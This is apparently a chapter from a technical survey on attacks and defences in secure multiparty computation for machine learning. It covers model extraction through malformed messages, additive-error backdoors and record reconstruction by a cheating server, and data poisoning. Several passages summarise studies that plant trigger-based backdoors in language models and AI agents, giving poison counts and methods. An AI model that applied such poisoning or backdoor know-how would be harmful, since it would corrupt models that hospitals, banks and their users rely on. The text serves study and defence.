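An ordinary program can test a condition and then run one of two branches. Servers working on shares cannot do this openly, because their choice of branch would give away the hidden condition. They compute both alternatives and combine them with a hidden bit b:

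z = y + b(x − y).

The result is x if b is 1 and y if b is 0. For any other b, the formula still produces a number, but in general it is neither x nor y.

Whether b can be anything other than 0 or 1 depends on where it comes from. A secure comparison inside the computation always outputs 0 or 1. If an owner supplies b, the servers have to trust the owner or check the value. In CipherCore, a software library for MPC, the selection operation returns an error unless the condition has the type "bit". Numbers of this type are shared modulo 2, so every combination of shares stands for either 0 or 1. In MPyC, the framework that Damie and colleagues used for their experiments, the condition is a secret number whose type does not by itself limit it to 0 and 1.

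The same issue comes up when the servers test whether a hidden number is positive. In the protocol of Miao and colleagues, the servers know one bit, s, and a client (their term for a data owner) knows another, c. The answer is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. To get this answer in shared form, the servers compute

s + (1 − 2s)c.

This equals c when s is 0 and 1 − c when s is 1. But the client shares c as an ordinary large integer, and the formula gives the intended answer only if that integer is 0 or 1.

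Training labels need to be bits for a different reason. Logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, adds one function, f, to the update rule for linear regression:

w_j ← w_j − α(f(x·w) − y)x_j,

where f squeezes the prediction into the range from 0 to 1. If the label y is 0 or 1, the difference f(x·w) − y lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot make a correction larger than the step size times the feature.

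Mohassel and Zhang wanted a replacement for f that takes less computation, so they tried low-degree polynomials, which have no such limit. These resemble f near the middle but give values far outside its range for large inputs. With the crudest polynomial they tried, the model reached 42 percent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 98.6 percent with f itself. They solved the problem with a function made of three straight pieces that stays within the range. This bounds the prediction, but the label, which enters the same subtraction, is still unbounded.

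With more than two classes, the usual label is a one-hot list, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else. For the ten digits, the label for "3" is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Each entry must be a bit, and the entries must add up to 1. The network's ten predictions also add up to 1, so when training subtracts the label from the prediction, the differences add up to 0. Any push towards one class therefore comes with an equal total push away from the others.

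Owners can encode input features in the same way. Damie and colleagues did this with records of Amazon employees' access requests, turning each property of a user or service into a group of zeros with a single 1. The resulting table had about 15,000 columns, and 99.95 percent of its entries were zeros.

### Sparse data

Storing all those zeros can make a computation impossible. For one of their matrix experiments, Damie and colleagues estimated that the usual format would need 19 terabytes of memory, compared with 60 gigabytes for a format that leaves out the zeros. In the usual format, a row is a list of numbers, one for each column. The compact format has more structure, which the owners have to get right.

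It stores a vector as a list of pairs, each with a coordinate (the position of a non-zero entry) and a value. Take two vectors of length 8:

x = (0, 3, 0, 0, 2, 0, 4, 0), stored as (2, 3), (5, 2), (7, 4)

y = (6, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 1, 0), stored as (1, 6), (5, 5), (7, 1)

To compute the product x·y, the servers join the two lists and sort them by coordinate with a protocol that hides the order. They then compare each pair in the sorted list with the next. If the coordinates match, they multiply the two values and add the result to a running total. They do all this on shares, so they never learn which coordinates matched.

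| Neighbours in the sorted list | Same coordinate? | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) and (2, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) and (5, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 2) and (5, 5) | 1 | 10 |
| (5, 5) and (7, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| (7, 4) and (7, 1) | 1 | 4 |

The total, 14, is the correct product. The method works because a coordinate occurs at most once in each vector's list, so two neighbours with the same coordinate must come from different vectors. The servers do not check for repeated coordinates within a list. Damie and colleagues assume there are none, as part of their general assumption about inputs.

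For whole matrices, each entry has a row and a column coordinate. The servers sort by column so that matching entries are next to each other, multiply them, and sort again by row to add up the results. Merging entries leaves placeholders, which the servers remove by secretly shuffling the list and then revealing which items are placeholders. This also reveals how many non-zeros the result contains, which Damie and colleagues treat as public because it is part of the output.

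Across these algorithms, the owners are trusted to supply four things:

- The coordinates must point to the right columns, with no column listed twice for the same row.
- The declared number of non-zeros must match the list. By default this number is public for every row, and it tells the servers how many items to process.
- If the exact number is too sensitive to publish, the owner must add padding, which means listing some zeros as if they were non-zeros until the row reaches an agreed length.
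- The owner must supply each coordinate already broken into bits, so that 5 becomes 1, 0, 1. The sorting protocol needs these bits.

The last item shows why a designer might rely on the owners. The servers could split the coordinates into bits themselves, and the bits would then be correct by construction. But this takes a lot of work on shared numbers, whereas an owner who knows the coordinate can do it with almost none. Damie and colleagues therefore gave the job to the owners, which means the servers must trust one more input.

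Padding takes some coordination, and the simplest rule is to pad every row to the length of the longest one. But in a dataset of book ratings that Damie and colleagues examined, 90 percent of the rows had fewer than 10 non-zeros while the longest had nearly 10,000, so this rule made the matrix almost as large as one that stores every zero. They propose a template that sets different lengths for different groups of rows, for example one for the shortest quarter and another for the longest one percent. For a dataset of film ratings, a template doubled the memory needed, while padding to the maximum increased it nearly a hundredfold.

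The owners can agree on a template without publishing their row lengths. Each owner secret-shares the number of non-zeros in every row, and the servers compute typical lengths from these hidden counts. If the typical length for one group is 15 but an owner needs 17, that owner secret-shares a scaling factor of about 1.13. The servers multiply all the lengths by the largest factor reported, and the owners then pad their rows and upload them. Because the owners must wait for the template before padding, they cannot send everything at once and disconnect. The template's quality also depends on the accuracy of the counts and factors they report.

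Another option is to publish the row lengths with differential privacy, adding random noise and a safety margin. The margin is large enough with very high probability, but not with certainty, so even honest owners may send rows that do not fit the template. Damie and colleagues write that the servers then have to abort the protocol and start again.

The servers can detect a row that is too long by counting the items they receive. However, they cannot tell from the shares whether the padding is all zeros, whether a row lists the same column twice, or whether each supplied bit is 0 or 1. To find out, they would have to run a separate check on the hidden values.

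### Multiplication triples from owners

Owners can also supply material unrelated to their records, such as the random triples used for multiplication. Preparing these triples is the slowest part of Mohassel and Zhang's standard system, but an owner could produce them with ordinary arithmetic by drawing two random numbers, multiplying them, and secret-sharing both numbers and their product.

In the faster variant by Mohassel and Zhang, the owners prepare the triples for their own data. Training uses each number in a record twice per pass through the dataset, once to make a prediction and once to correct the coefficients. An owner with 1,000 records of 10 features would therefore supply 60,000 triples for three passes. In the 2017 measurements on a fast local network, 10,000 multiplications took 0.16 or 53 seconds in total when the servers prepared the triples, depending on the cryptographic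 method, and typically milliseconds when the owners did.

The owners do not know whose records will end up in the same batch, so they cannot prepare triples for whole matrices. As a result, the servers have to exchange and store more data during training. Mohassel and Zhang still considered this variant the most promising for practical use.

Its security guarantee is weaker because it assumes that no server colludes with an owner. An owner knows the random numbers that hide the model's coefficients in some training steps. If that owner colludes with a server, the two can work out the coefficients at those steps, which indirectly leaks information about other owners' records.

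The triples also have to be correct, because the multiplication formula from the two-server example assumes that c = ab. Any error in c carries over directly into the product. Mohassel and Zhang write that training is correct and secure as long as the triples are correct, which holds for the passive owners they consider.

In 2024, Miao and colleagues extended the idea and removed the need to trust the owners with this task. In their system, clients stay involved during training and help with sign tests and divisions as well as multiplications. The basic version assumes passive clients. A second version tolerates active clients by making them prove their work with cut-and-choose, which catches cheating by checking random samples.

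Suppose the servers want to check 1,024 triples from a client. The client first has to produce 4,100 new ones. The servers open 4 of these at random and verify the multiplication directly. They then shuffle the remaining 4,096 into 1,024 groups of four and use each group to test one of the original triples. For an original triple (x, y, z) and a new one (a, b, c), they compute

(xy − z) − (ab − c)

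without revealing either triple. If both triples are correct, the result is zero. A false triple can pass only if all four triples in its group are wrong by exactly the same amount. The client has to create the new triples before it knows which ones the servers will open or how they will group the rest. By the bound that Miao and colleagues prove, its chance of getting away with this is less than one in 10 trillion.

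The servers check the results of sign tests in a similar way. Altogether, the protection made training take 2.55 to 4.95 times as long as in the passive version, but it was still far faster than Mohassel and Zhang's standard system. However, both servers must follow the protocol, and the adversary may control either a client or a server, but not both.

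## Attacks that send malformed messages

Miao and colleagues check the clients' triples and sign tests because a client that stays online can send a wrong message at any point during training. Protocols designed for passive adversaries have no such checks, so a participant who sends wrong messages may be able to copy a secret model, plant a backdoor or recover other people's data, even if all the inputs are well-formed.

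### A client that copies the model

Suppose a company sells predictions from a model it wants to keep secret, and its customers want to keep their data, such as baby monitor video, secret too. In a two-party protocol for this setting, the server holds the model and the client holds the input. The client should learn only the prediction, and the server should learn nothing about the input.

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that in many of the fastest protocols of this type, a client who breaks the rules can recover the server's model. The work assumes a passive server and an active client, which it calls the client-malicious setting. In slides for a talk on the work, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues justify distrusting the client more by pointing out that there is only one server, while clients are numerous, have varying motives and can easily remain anonymous.

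Copying a neural network through its predictions is normally slow because the network alternates layers of weighted sums with non-linear layers, which often replace negative numbers with zero. Such a layer outputs 0 whether it receives −3 or −300, so much of the information about the earlier weights never reaches the prediction. Without the non-linear layers, the network would be a system of linear equations, and a client with enough predictions could solve it for the weights.

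In the protocols that Lehmkuhl and colleagues attacked, the client and server hold additive shares of every intermediate value. The client cannot read these values, but it can change them, since adding 10 to its own share adds 10 to the hidden value. This lets the client stop the non-linear layers from erasing information. The server sees only random-looking shares and does not detect the changes.

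The attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best method known in 2021 that used only ordinary predictions. It also recovered the weights exactly, whereas the earlier method approximated them. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, the number of queries depends on how many weights the network has, not on its depth. They tested the attack on networks 100 times deeper than the earlier method had handled. Checking the client's input at the start would not prevent the attack, because the client carries it out with later messages.

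### Checking what the client sends

In response, Lehmkuhl and colleagues built a protocol, also called Muse, that attaches authentication tags to the client's shares. In the simplest form, the server picks a secret number μ, and for each hidden value x the two parties also hold shares of the tag μx. A client that changes x to x + δ would have to change the tag by μδ, which it cannot do without guessing μ. The server can detect the change by checking whether the values and tags still match.

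Muse does most of the extra work for this protection in a preparation phase, before the client has an input. Once the input arrives, Muse is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than a comparable passive protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) reports that, with preparation included, Muse requires at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi, the passive protocol on which it builds. Muse was still 13.4 to 21 times faster than the existing protocols that protected against malicious clients.

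Most of Muse's overhead came from computing the non-linear layers together with their tags. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) kept the same threat model but introduced a new protocol for these layers. Its system sent 23 to 29 times less data than Muse and ran up to 11.4 times faster. It also outperformed the best passive system of the time, so checking the client did not require Muse's large overhead.

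More recently, Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026), in *CRISP*, reduced communication by up to 94 percent and delay by up to 43 percent compared with SIMC. They also reported a possible weakness in SIMC, which uses garbled circuits, a technique for evaluating a function in encrypted form. Other researchers have developed many ways to speed up garbled circuits. If an implementer combines SIMC with circuits that can be reused for several inputs, the client may learn the inputs and outputs of the non-linear layers. The client could then recover the weights even without sending any malformed messages. In an experiment on one layer of a seven-layer network, the mean squared error of the recovered weights stayed below 0.0001.

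SIMC's security proof covers only the basic protocol, so this does not refute it. But a company running an optimised version cannot rely on that proof alone.

### Adding a third server

Another way to reduce the overhead is to add a third party. In *Don't Eject the Impostor*, Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues (2024) consider an online shop that buys credit scores for its customers. They assume that the shop might cheat but that the scoring company is passive. If the company adds a second server that does not collude with the first, two of the three computing parties are honest, and the protocol no longer needs the computationally heavy cryptography of two-party systems.

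They designed two protocols for this arrangement. In Socium, the shop takes part in computing every prediction. Socium is based on SWIFT, which protects against cheating by any one of the three parties. In Auxiliator, the shop only helps to prepare random material in advance, and the other two servers compute the predictions. The honest servers can check that material before any customer data arrive, so the prediction phase is as fast as in ASTRA, the passive protocol that Auxiliator is based on.

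The table shows Brüggemann and colleagues' figures for how much data the parties exchange for one prediction. One network recognises handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and the other recognises objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10). For the actively secure three-party protocols, the figures are for the checking method that sends the least data.

| Protocol | Who may cheat | Digits | Photographs |
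|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | Nobody | 1.5 MB | 24.6 MB |
| Auxiliator | One known party, which only helps with preparation | 1.5 MB | 24.8 MB |
| Socium | One known party, which helps to compute predictions | 3.1 MB | 51.0 MB |
| SWIFT | Any one of the three | 4.2 MB | 69.0 MB |
| SIMC | The client, with no third party | 183 MB | 2,380 MB |

Auxiliator's protection adds less than 2 percent to the communication when it uses a checking method that requires more local computation. A second method computes less but sends more, bringing total communication to about four times that of ASTRA. The time savings are also smaller than the table might suggest. Brüggemann and colleagues implemented only the second method, and with it Socium was 1.07 to 2.31 times as fast as SIMC on a local network.

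The shop also has to trust that nobody will combine the two servers' shares, because the combined shares would reveal its customers' data. Brüggemann and colleagues suggest that the scoring company could run both servers in different places or have another firm run one of them. A shop might reasonably insist on the second option, since it is hard to verify that a company holding both shares keeps them separate. SIMC avoids this problem because it has only one server.

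### Errors added by a server

In training on outsourced data, the hospitals have left and only the servers can still send wrong messages. Many passive protocols with an honest majority limit what a cheating server can achieve. When the servers multiply two hidden numbers x and y, the cheater can choose a number ε and make the result

xy + ε

instead of xy. This is called an additive error. The cheater has to choose ε without knowing x or y. It has no such opportunity when the servers add two numbers, because each server does this on its own shares.

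The earlier example of Shamir sharing modulo 17 shows how such an error arises. To multiply 5 by 3, the servers combined their local products 6, 9 and 7 into 3·6 − 3·9 + 7, which is 15. If the third server uses 8 instead of 7, the result is 16. The server can raise the product by 1 in this way without knowing 5 or 3. If it then shares the 8 correctly, all three servers hold consistent shares of 16, and no later check on the format of the shares will detect the error.

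*Efficient Multi-Party Computation* credits Genkin and others with observing that, in several natural protocols, anything an active adversary does amounts to adding blind errors of this kind. In *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks*, Genkin, Ishai and colleagues (2015) used this to build secure protocols by rewriting a computation to withstand additive errors and then running the rewritten version under a passive protocol. If the servers skip the rewriting, the errors go straight into the result.

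It is not obvious that someone could do much harm by blindly adding numbers to a computation with millions of hidden values. Jagielski and colleagues note that this is partly why people have considered passive security sufficient for training.

### A backdoor in clean data

In 2020, Escudero and colleagues tested additive errors on support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, using untampered training data. The cheating server tried to plant a backdoor triggered by a single pixel, similar to the backdoors that attackers plant through data. When classifying digits, the model only had to tell zeros from ones.

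| Dataset | Training | Test accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Honest | 99.1% | 1.9% |
| MNIST | With additive errors | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Honest | 50% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | With additive errors | 57.6% | 100% |

Accuracy on ordinary digits rose slightly. The attack exploits directions in which the data hardly varies. If a pixel has almost the same value in every normal image, the model can give it a large weight without changing its predictions on those images, and the weight matters only when someone alters that pixel. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence, because the honestly trained model was right only half the time.

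The model with the backdoor would have passed the accuracy test that Escudero and colleagues had suggested as a possible substitute for active security. They presented the work as preliminary, and they thought then that a cheating server could easily spoil the result but would find it much harder to break privacy.

### Altered models and recovered records

Five years later, Jagielski and colleagues found that privacy was also at risk. They again assumed that the cheating server could introduce only additive errors. It could not see the training data or the model's coefficients, so it had to plan its errors in advance. They found general ways to shift a record's correction to the model by a fixed amount, to cancel it in some kinds of model, and to magnify it.

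The attacks were tested on logistic regression and small two-layer neural networks. The main datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), Purchase and Texas. For Purchase and Texas, the attacker had 20,000 records of its own from the same source as the 20,000 training records. A real attacker without similar data might do worse.

In all their experiments, Jagielski and colleagues simulated the training on unencrypted data instead of running an MPC protocol. They used the approximations common in MPC and inserted errors where a cheating server could have caused them. They also used floating-point numbers instead of fixed-point encoding, which they do not expect to matter much. They note that fixed-point systems may offer further openings for attack, for example when the servers truncate products.

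With logistic regression, the backdoors worked almost every time. The server could also make the model misclassify five chosen test cases, and this attack always succeeded on all three datasets. Average accuracy never fell by more than 2.3 percent. Backdoors in neural networks were also very successful, and accuracy fell by at most 4 percent. In a real project, the hospitals would have no honestly trained model to compare with, so they could easily overlook losses of this size.

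Magnifying a record's effect on the model makes it easier to tell that the record was in the training set. The table shows the share of training records an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 records outside the training set.

| Dataset and model | Honest training | With additive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 0.18% | 4.8% |
| Texas, logistic regression | 3.0% | 76.0% |
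| Purchase, logistic regression | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Texas, neural network | 0.8% | 46.6% |
| Purchase, neural network | 0.4% | 6.0% |

The attack's effect and the damage to the model both vary a lot between datasets. Accuracy fell by at most 2 percent on Fashion-MNIST but by 8 percent for the neural network on Purchase. To expose a particular person, the server would also have to know where that person's record comes in the training order. Otherwise, it exposes whichever record is at the position it attacks.

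A server willing to ruin the model can go further and recover a whole training record. In ten trials on Fashion-MNIST, the reconstructed images looked almost identical to the originals. The average pixel error was 1.7 percent of the brightness range with logistic regression and 3.6 percent with the neural network. The attack reduced the model's accuracy to 10 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes. Everyone would notice the drop, so the attack suits someone who cares more about getting the record than about their reputation.

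In these attacks, the errors put information about a record into the model's coefficients. The attacker reads it there after the servers release the model, without reading the secret shares. A passive protocol may therefore hide every value during the computation, even from a cheating server, and still leak private information through the released model. The results on membership and reconstruction do not apply directly to a model that stays in shares and is never queried, but such a model would still contain backdoors.

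A cheating server can also harm one participant more than the others. Jagielski and colleagues simulated joint training by five US states, each with 1,000 census records, and had the server target California. The neural network's accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points for California and by 2.7 points on average for the other four. For this attack, the server also has to know which participant each record came from. In the outsourced setting it may well know this, since the hospitals upload their data separately.

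### What active security fixes

An actively secure protocol stops all of these attacks by servers because it detects additive errors. It also makes training slower, so Jagielski and colleagues looked for faster partial measures. The attacks that magnify a record's effect depend on one function near the end of each prediction. In one existing system, this function takes less than 1 percent of the computing time, so protecting it alone would add little overhead. The researchers warn that attackers might adapt.

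Shifting the corrections is harder to prevent, because the server can interfere with so many multiplications. If the servers could check a random fraction α of all multiplications, an attacker who made p errors would escape with probability

(1 − α)^p.

The attacks on Fashion-MNIST altered about 1.5 million multiplications. Checking one in 50,000 multiplications would miss such an attack less than once in a trillion times. But Jagielski and colleagues do not know how to build an efficient protocol that keeps the attacker from learning in advance which multiplications the servers will check. They also did not try to minimize the number of errors, and they think far fewer might be enough for an attack.

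Other researchers are developing general methods for making passively secure protocols secure against active attackers. *Efficiently Compiling Secure Computation Protocols From Passive to Active Security*, by Blanton, Murphy and Yuan, extends these methods beyond additions and multiplications, since many practical protocols also use other basic operations. The resulting protocols are secure "with abort", which means that a cheater can stop the computation but cannot make the others accept a wrong result.

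Active security does not restrict which queries a client may send. Muse removes the shortcut to the model's weights, but a client can still build an approximate copy from the answers to ordinary queries. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes another attack that uses only queries. The client submits slightly altered versions of an image until the system misclassifies it, for example until a face recognition system identifies a stranger as an administrator. The attack works on systems that return a score for each possible answer, because the client can use the scores to check whether it is getting closer. It needed 3 to 8 times fewer queries than earlier attacks of this type.

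Xue and colleagues present this as an attack by a malicious client on passive protocols, but every query is a valid input, so authentication tags would not reveal it. Their defence instead adds noise in the last layers of the network to make the scores less useful to the attacker. In their tests, this reduced the attack's success rate by about 92 percent.

The same limit applies to the training data. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the server worked with a data owner who had contributed a few mislabelled records. For logistic regression on the Texas data, the mislabelled records alone caused the intended errors in 8 percent of cases, and with the server's help they did so every time. An actively secure protocol would prevent the server from helping, but the records would still cause the errors in 8 percent of cases. Jagielski and colleagues add that an owner who contributed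 more mislabelled records would not need the server's help.

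## How poisoned data change the model's behaviour

A data owner who contributes enough manipulated records can corrupt the model even if every server follows the protocol. If the false records are correctly formatted, the protocol produces the same corrupted model as ordinary training on the pooled data, apart from small numerical errors.

### How training learns a false rule

Suppose a logistic regression model is trained to distinguish handwritten ones (label 0) from sevens (label 1). One owner adds images of ones that have a white pixel in the top left corner and labels them as sevens. Under the update rule, each such image changes a pixel's coefficient by −α(f(x·w) − y)x_j. If the model gives such an image a 2 percent chance of being a seven, then f(x·w) − y is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98. The corner pixel has the value 1, so its coefficient rises by 0.98α. The coefficients of the pixels in the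 pen stroke rise too, but the correctly labelled images of ones lower them again. Those images don't change the corner's coefficient, because their corner pixel is black and so x_j is zero. The corner's coefficient keeps rising until a white pixel there is enough to make the model classify a one as a seven.

Every step of this is correct arithmetic on consistent shares, so active security does not help.

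### One poisoned owner out of twenty

In 2022, Chaudhari and colleagues tested such attacks in real MPC training, with 16 fractional bits and the usual approximations of nonlinear functions. They used four settings, each with at most one corrupt server: two or three servers with passive security, and three or four with active security.

For the backdoor, one owner added 100 images with the trigger and the false label. For the targeted attack, the owner used a separate model to help choose 100 test cases, then added them to the training data with wrong labels. In one version, that model had classified the cases correctly and with high confidence, which should make them hard to poison. In the other, its confidence had been low.

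The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when a single owner was poisoned.

| Data and model | Owners | Backdoor | Targeted, confident cases | Targeted, unsure cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten ones and sevens, logistic regression | 20 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| All ten digits (MNIST), logistic regression | 20 | 100% | 83% | 90% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), neural network with three hidden layers | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

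Active security made no difference to the attacks' success. Results for the digits one and seven were similar in all four settings. For all ten digits and for the clothing images, success rates were identical with three passively secure servers and four actively secure ones. Chaudhari and colleagues ran similar attacks on census records, using a value in a single field as the trigger. They also used a dataset of photographs and one of handwriting from 100 people, mainly to evaluate their defence, which combines the votes of separately trained models.

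The targeted attack is less realistic than the backdoor because the attacker has to know the exact cases in advance. A corrupt hospital, for example, could target only patients whose records it already holds. Some cases are also easier to poison than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the common practice of averaging over randomly chosen targets, which hides this difference. It recommends testing attacks on the hardest targets, and the confident cases in the table are an attempt to do this.

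### What accuracy tests miss

The model that mistook ones with a white corner for sevens still classified about 99 percent of ordinary test images correctly, even when ten of the 20 owners had poisoned data. The corner is black in those images, so the corrupted coefficient has no effect on them. Accuracy on the training data does not reveal the backdoor either. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) points out that a model with a backdoor also has a low error on the corrupted training set, since it has learned the false labels along with the true ones.

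Chaudhari and colleagues describe both kinds of attack as undetectable by standard accuracy measures. The claim is convincing for the backdoors but less so for the targeted attacks. On ones and sevens, the targeted attacks lowered test accuracy by about 10 percent for the confident cases and 5 percent for the unsure ones. Telling a one from a seven is easy, so an experienced user would probably wonder why the model did so badly. On the ten digits and the clothing, accuracy was only about 2 points lower than with the backdoor, a difference hospitals could easily overlook.

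An attacker can plant a backdoor even when every label is correct. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), a model learned to drive from recorded demonstrations. The attacker added a small red patch to some images in which the demonstrator was accelerating but left the recorded actions unchanged, so comparing the labels with the images would have found no false labels. With 2.3 percent of the data altered, the patch controlled the model's behaviour almost every time. Without the patch, the model drove much like a clean one.

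### False associations without a trigger

A backdoor is useful only to someone who can later put the trigger into an input. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2018), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, studied an attack that needs no further action once the data are poisoned. In their example, several banks train a joint model to decide on mortgage applications. One bank alters its records so that the model associates a customer's gender or race with rejection. The other banks then turn away good customers, who may go to the dishonest bank.

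Hayes and Ohrimenko assumed a server that all parties trust instead of running an MPC protocol. They divided each dataset among ten parties and let one of them set the chosen attribute and the false label in some of its records. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's label to people or texts with that attribute, both when 5 percent of the pooled data was contaminated and when none was.

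| False association | Clean data | 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Black people and low education | 0% | 22% |
| Single men and missed credit card payments | 11% | 23% |
| The word "Computer" and baseball | 0% | 37% |
| The word "BMW" and baseball | 0% | 38% |

The false association has a weaker effect than a backdoor, probably because the honest parties' data contradict it. Other banks have many single male customers who pay their bills, and each of those records pushes the coefficient back. But the false association affects real people without any further work by the attacker.

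The server in this study gave each party the joint model only if it made fewer errors than a model trained on that party's data alone. The contaminated models passed this test because the benefit of ten times as much data outweighed the damage from contamination. A consortium that judges its joint model by whether it beats the members' own models could therefore accept a contaminated one.

Hayes and Ohrimenko also tried more specific checks. Accuracy for each label clearly signalled contamination in the census data when 10 percent of the records were contaminated, but less clearly with fewer. Leaving out one party at a time and testing the model on that party's data showed almost no difference when 1 to 8 percent of the data were contaminated. A statistical comparison of the parties' attributes did better, exposing an attacker in the census data who had altered more than 5 percent of its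 own records, though not one who had altered 1 percent.

If ten parties contribute equal amounts of data, an attacker who controls one of them must alter half of its own records to contaminate 5 percent of the pool. The statistical comparison should therefore have caught the census attack in the table. However, the comparison works only if honest parties have similar data, which a cancer centre and a general hospital do not. It was also unsuitable for text. Under MPC, the servers would have to run it on secret shares of the data.

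### Number of poisoned records

Rose and colleagues note that stealthy attacks can work by poisoning less than 1 percent of the training data. Recent work suggests that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share of the data. If so, a consortium would gain less protection from adding honest members, even though each one dilutes the poison. All of this evidence comes from ordinary training, mostly of language models.

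In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

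The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

The required number differs a lot from one task to another:

- *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a reliable backdoor from 23 poisoned examples, or 4.2 percent of a small fine-tuning set. A larger model needed no more than 15.
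- *SilentCall* (2026), which covers 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor for AI agents, reports no success below 750 poisoned examples, even in training sets that were almost half poison. Success became common from about 1,000.
- In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the trigger was a set of text strings that all had to appear together. With ten strings, most runs failed to learn the backdoor from 10,000 examples.

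The logistic regression example suggests why dilution is a poor defence. Clean images do not change the corner's coefficient, so adding more of them does not undo the effect of the poisoned ones. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a related question in a mathematical model of a single artificial neuron, where dilution offers some protection but much less than one might expect. As the poisoned share π of the data shrinks, the attacker needs a stronger trigger. The required strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the neuron cannot learn new features, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can. When the share becomes 10,000 times smaller, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger in the first case and 10 times stronger in the second.

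A large hospital with tens of thousands of records controls far more records than any of the successful attacks needed. If these results carry over to medical records, adding honest hospitals would improve the model but do little to stop a backdoor. Each added hospital would also be another organisation that an intruder could break into.

### Clean data that strengthen the poison

Clean data can make an attack work better. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy gave German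 answers to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others.

The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. The name and the task of continuing a list always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to pick the task. The clean examples have the task without the name, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simplified regression model, the share of the hidden behaviour that the trigger brings out is

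L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76 percent. With only 100 poisoned examples, L stays below about 6 percent no matter how much clean data there is.

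Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect in a small image classifier. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch then made the network read 9.8 percent of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although the attacker had not poisoned those digits. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5 percent. The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean images, but the clean images spread the backdoor to other digits.

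The effect was strongest when the clean data had the same task and format as the poisoned data. In pooled training, the other hospitals' records closely match the poisoned records in both respects. A consortium might train a trial model on each member's data separately, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoor after combining the datasets.

The evidence for this is still thin. Apart from the image classifier, the experiments used two small language models and ordinary fine-tuning. In one variant of the German experiment, the effect vanished when the researchers replaced the AdamW optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent, which Chaudhari and colleagues used in MPC. Whether pooling strengthens poison in MPC training is an open question.

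### Conditions that weaken attacks

A backdoor may not last. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text only, their backdoors slowly weakened. They did not test whether backdoors survive the later stages of training that turn a language model into an assistant. Hospitals that regularly retrain a model on new, clean records might weaken a backdoor in the same way, provided the old poisoned records are no longer in the training set.

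An attacker can also use too much poison. In *SilentCall*, the clean examples kept the backdoor limited to inputs with the trigger. The attacker therefore needed enough poison to establish the backdoor but no more poison than clean data, or the behaviour would also appear on inputs without the trigger.

The strongest doubts about realism come from federated learning, where data owners send in model updates. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) compares backdoors under the usual idealised conditions and under practical ones, where the system picks participants at random each round and their data differ. Under practical conditions, fewer attacks worked, the results were less stable, and the attacks did more damage to the model's ordinary performance. Backdoors remained a real threat, but earlier tests had overstated it.

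Only part of this applies to the outsourced setting. Hospitals' data differ, and Chaudhari and colleagues allowed for moderate differences by giving data owners unequal mixtures of classes. But participants are not selected at random. Each hospital uploads its records once, and the servers train on all of them, including any poisoned ones, in every pass.

In another respect, the outsourced setting is harder for the attacker. *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning in federated learning (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers 15 attacks, of which only two work purely by changing data. The others also manipulate the training or the updates, for example by magnifying a malicious update until it replaces the joint model. A hospital that has uploaded its records and disconnected cannot manipulate either. It could still use the two data-only attacks, one of which is the type of backdoor that succeeded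 every time in Chaudhari and colleagues' MPC experiments.

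## How poisoned data make a model reveal other owners' records

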